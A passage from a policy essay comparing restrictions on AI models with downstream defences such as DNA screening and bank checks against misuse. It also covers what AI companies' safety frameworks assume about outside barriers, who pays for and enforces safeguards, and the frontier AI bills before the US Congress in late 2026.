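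Toner doesn't promise that this approach will work. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

### Restricting the AI itself

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later controls, but they think restricting capabilities is justified when other controls aren't effective enough, the harm would be severe, and the restriction can target misuse without hindering many honest users. They compare this to how governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading because nobody has a good defence against them.

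The case for controls on the AI is weak for phishing, since email filters and payment checks can stop much of it, and stronger for chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering AI models that design medicines only through a service that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results. Some offenders might train their own model instead, but fewer people would be able to cause harm.

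Whether a restriction is targeted enough can change as the technology improves. For instance, Anthropic's retrained biology filter for Fable 5 is much closer to being targeted enough than the original was.

Anderljung and Hazell particularly like upstream measures that make later controls work better, because these hardly affect honest users. One example is Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-designed proteins, which gives a DNA supplier information about an order without stopping anyone from designing a protein.

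Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want stronger restrictions. Their 2025 paper proposes keeping catastrophic capabilities away from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, protecting model parameters from theft and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that even one attack could be catastrophic, but doubts that such a system could work for more than a couple of years without becoming very intrusive.

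### How much time is there?

The length of the buffer matters to everyone in this debate. Kapoor and Narayanan put it at a few months but don't measure it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, and that a single high-end gaming chip could run models that matched the best ones of six to twelve months earlier. These estimates come from benchmarks, so they may understate the gap in practical work. Toner thinks an ability often takes a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip.

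Physical defences have taken longer than that. In February 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that ability had begun. The White House issued its new DNA screening policy 21 months later, and it won't take full effect until October 2027, 32 months after the warning. Monrad and colleagues don't expect to reach their own screening targets until 2030.

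This delay was mostly political, since a framework for screening already existed in 2024. But people who rely on the buffer still have to plan for political delays. A three-month lead would cover only about a quarter of the 340 days the new policy allows for its introduction.

Software defences can move faster. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that updated DNA screening tools performed well against AI-altered designs, but concluded that new approaches were still urgently needed. The updated tools only help once suppliers install them and someone reviews what they flag.

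### Will the later steps stay difficult?

If AI made every later step easy, downstream controls would only delay an attacker. That hasn't happened in biology. According to WinBuzzer, a 2025 National Academies report found that substantial barriers still prevented people from using AI to design a pandemic pathogen from scratch. But the report predates the current models, and its finding is less relevant to someone copying a known pathogen.

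Barriers that an institution can strengthen are also more dependable than offenders' lack of skill. For fraud, this favours Kapoor and Narayanan's approach, because banks and employers can adjust their checks after each loss. Adjusting after a failure helps much less with a pandemic, where a single failure could be a disaster, which is why Relman wants AI companies to add their own controls.

### What AI companies assume about later steps

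Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities would be too dangerous to release without more safeguards. The companies' judgments often depend on later steps that they don't control. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it judged in the system card that the model did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model couldn't replace. OpenAI was therefore relying partly on the difficulty of laboratory work. Anthropic similarly assumes that rare experts remain hard to recruit when it judges that its 2026 models don't replace them.

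Meta built this reasoning into the thresholds of its February 2025 framework. It promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it couldn't reduce the risk. If a model gave significant help but didn't make the whole scenario possible because some other obstacle remained, Meta would only hold back its release.

xAI's 2025 framework looks for critical steps in a route to harm and adds safeguards to inhibit users from getting past them. This is a sensible use of limited effort. But if people can get the same help from another company's model or from an accomplice, the remaining protection comes from steps that xAI did not try to block.

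An AI company has to make some assumptions about the outside world, or it would have to treat every chemistry lesson as a potential catastrophe. But a barrier can weaken after a model is released, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a company assumes that DNA suppliers stop 90% of dangerous orders, but they stop only 50%. Five times as many dangerous orders get through as the company expected, so its estimate of the risk from that route is five times too low.

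Nobody seems to be responsible for checking this. When the US programme for security at chemical sites lapsed in 2023, even the agency that had run it didn't assess the effects. According to the Belfer Center, safeguards on the most advanced AI models are mostly voluntary, and DNA screening isn't mandatory across the whole private market. If AI companies and suppliers each rely on the other's safeguards, both may do too little.

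Assumptions about later steps need stronger evidence before an open-weight release, because the developer can't tighten the model's safeguards afterwards if a barrier fails.

The published frameworks give outsiders little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. The scores are based on the companies' written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

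Stelling and colleagues want companies to keep verifying that their safeguards work as threats change. Companies could do the same for outside barriers by naming each one they rely on, citing its latest test and saying what they would do if it failed. NIST's planned tests of DNA screening could provide some of this evidence.

### Who pays, and who can enforce the rules?

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* explains that developers pay first for preventive rules and usually pass the cost on to customers. If society responds only after harm occurs, victims bear the losses first and may never recover them. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. But someone still has to pay, possibly a hospital that never wanted the AI system. This is a good argument for making AI companies contribute, although better defences also stop offenders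 who don't use AI.

| Who acts | What they can see | Who pays first | Who can enforce the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | Requests and answers on models they host | The company | Some US states and the EU |
| DNA and chemical suppliers | The order and the buyer | The supplier | US research funders, for federally funded DNA buyers; national authorities, for explosives precursors in the EU |
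| Banks | Payments and accounts | The bank | Financial regulators, including through compulsory repayment in the UK |
| Employers | Their own staff and networks | The employer | Data protection authorities, in some cases |
| Governments | Records the law lets them combine | Taxpayers | Legislatures, auditors and courts |

Banks face the strongest incentives, because they risk very large penalties as well as the cost of repaying victims. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine an AI company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a violation is hard to show when the company has only promised to act "as appropriate."

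Some suppliers want governments to make safety measures mandatory for all of them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack argues that biosecurity shouldn't depend on every company choosing safety over revenue. Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes synthetic DNA, and may share other suppliers' commercial interest in a common rule. Opponents object to the cost to small companies and also argue that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective, according to Quartz (2026).

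A coalition of advocacy groups makes a similar argument about AI companies in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), one of its members. The coalition wants the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, because it doesn't trust the companies to write their own rules.

Enforcement also requires knowledge that AI companies may not have. Edward You, a former FBI agent, helped develop the 2010 guidance on DNA screening. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he writes that those involved did much more to identify dangerous sequences than to understand buyers' intentions. He would now include people who understand logistics and supplier-customer relationships. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more generally that the expertise needed to prevent harm often lies outside the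 companies that develop AI models.

### The bills before Congress

Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models were before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues write that the proposals differ in how much they would demand of AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

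As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills put no duties on DNA suppliers, chemical sellers, banks or ordinary employers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This seems aimed at AI systems that act harmfully on their own, and may not help the victim of a person who deliberately misused one. The summary in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, likewise focuses on AI companies' safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency.

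An earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, did include a measure for later steps. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would have kept a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity threat information in force until 2035. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act came out of that draft. But Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes only duties for AI developers, such as audits and incident reports. Similarly, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that state laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

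Congress is considering controls on later steps separately, in measures such as the DNA screening bills. This makes some sense, because a regulator that understands AI models may know little about chemical sales or bank transfers. But the new AI regulator could still require developers to state which outside barriers they rely on, and ask the agencies responsible whether those barriers are working. It could also pass on relevant incident reports to suppliers and banks.

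The bills would also partly address Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about emergency powers, since Congress would set the rules through ordinary legislation. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to approving models. The SAFE AI Act would still give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, those measures would begin in autumn 2028, about a year after the new DNA screening policy takes full effect.
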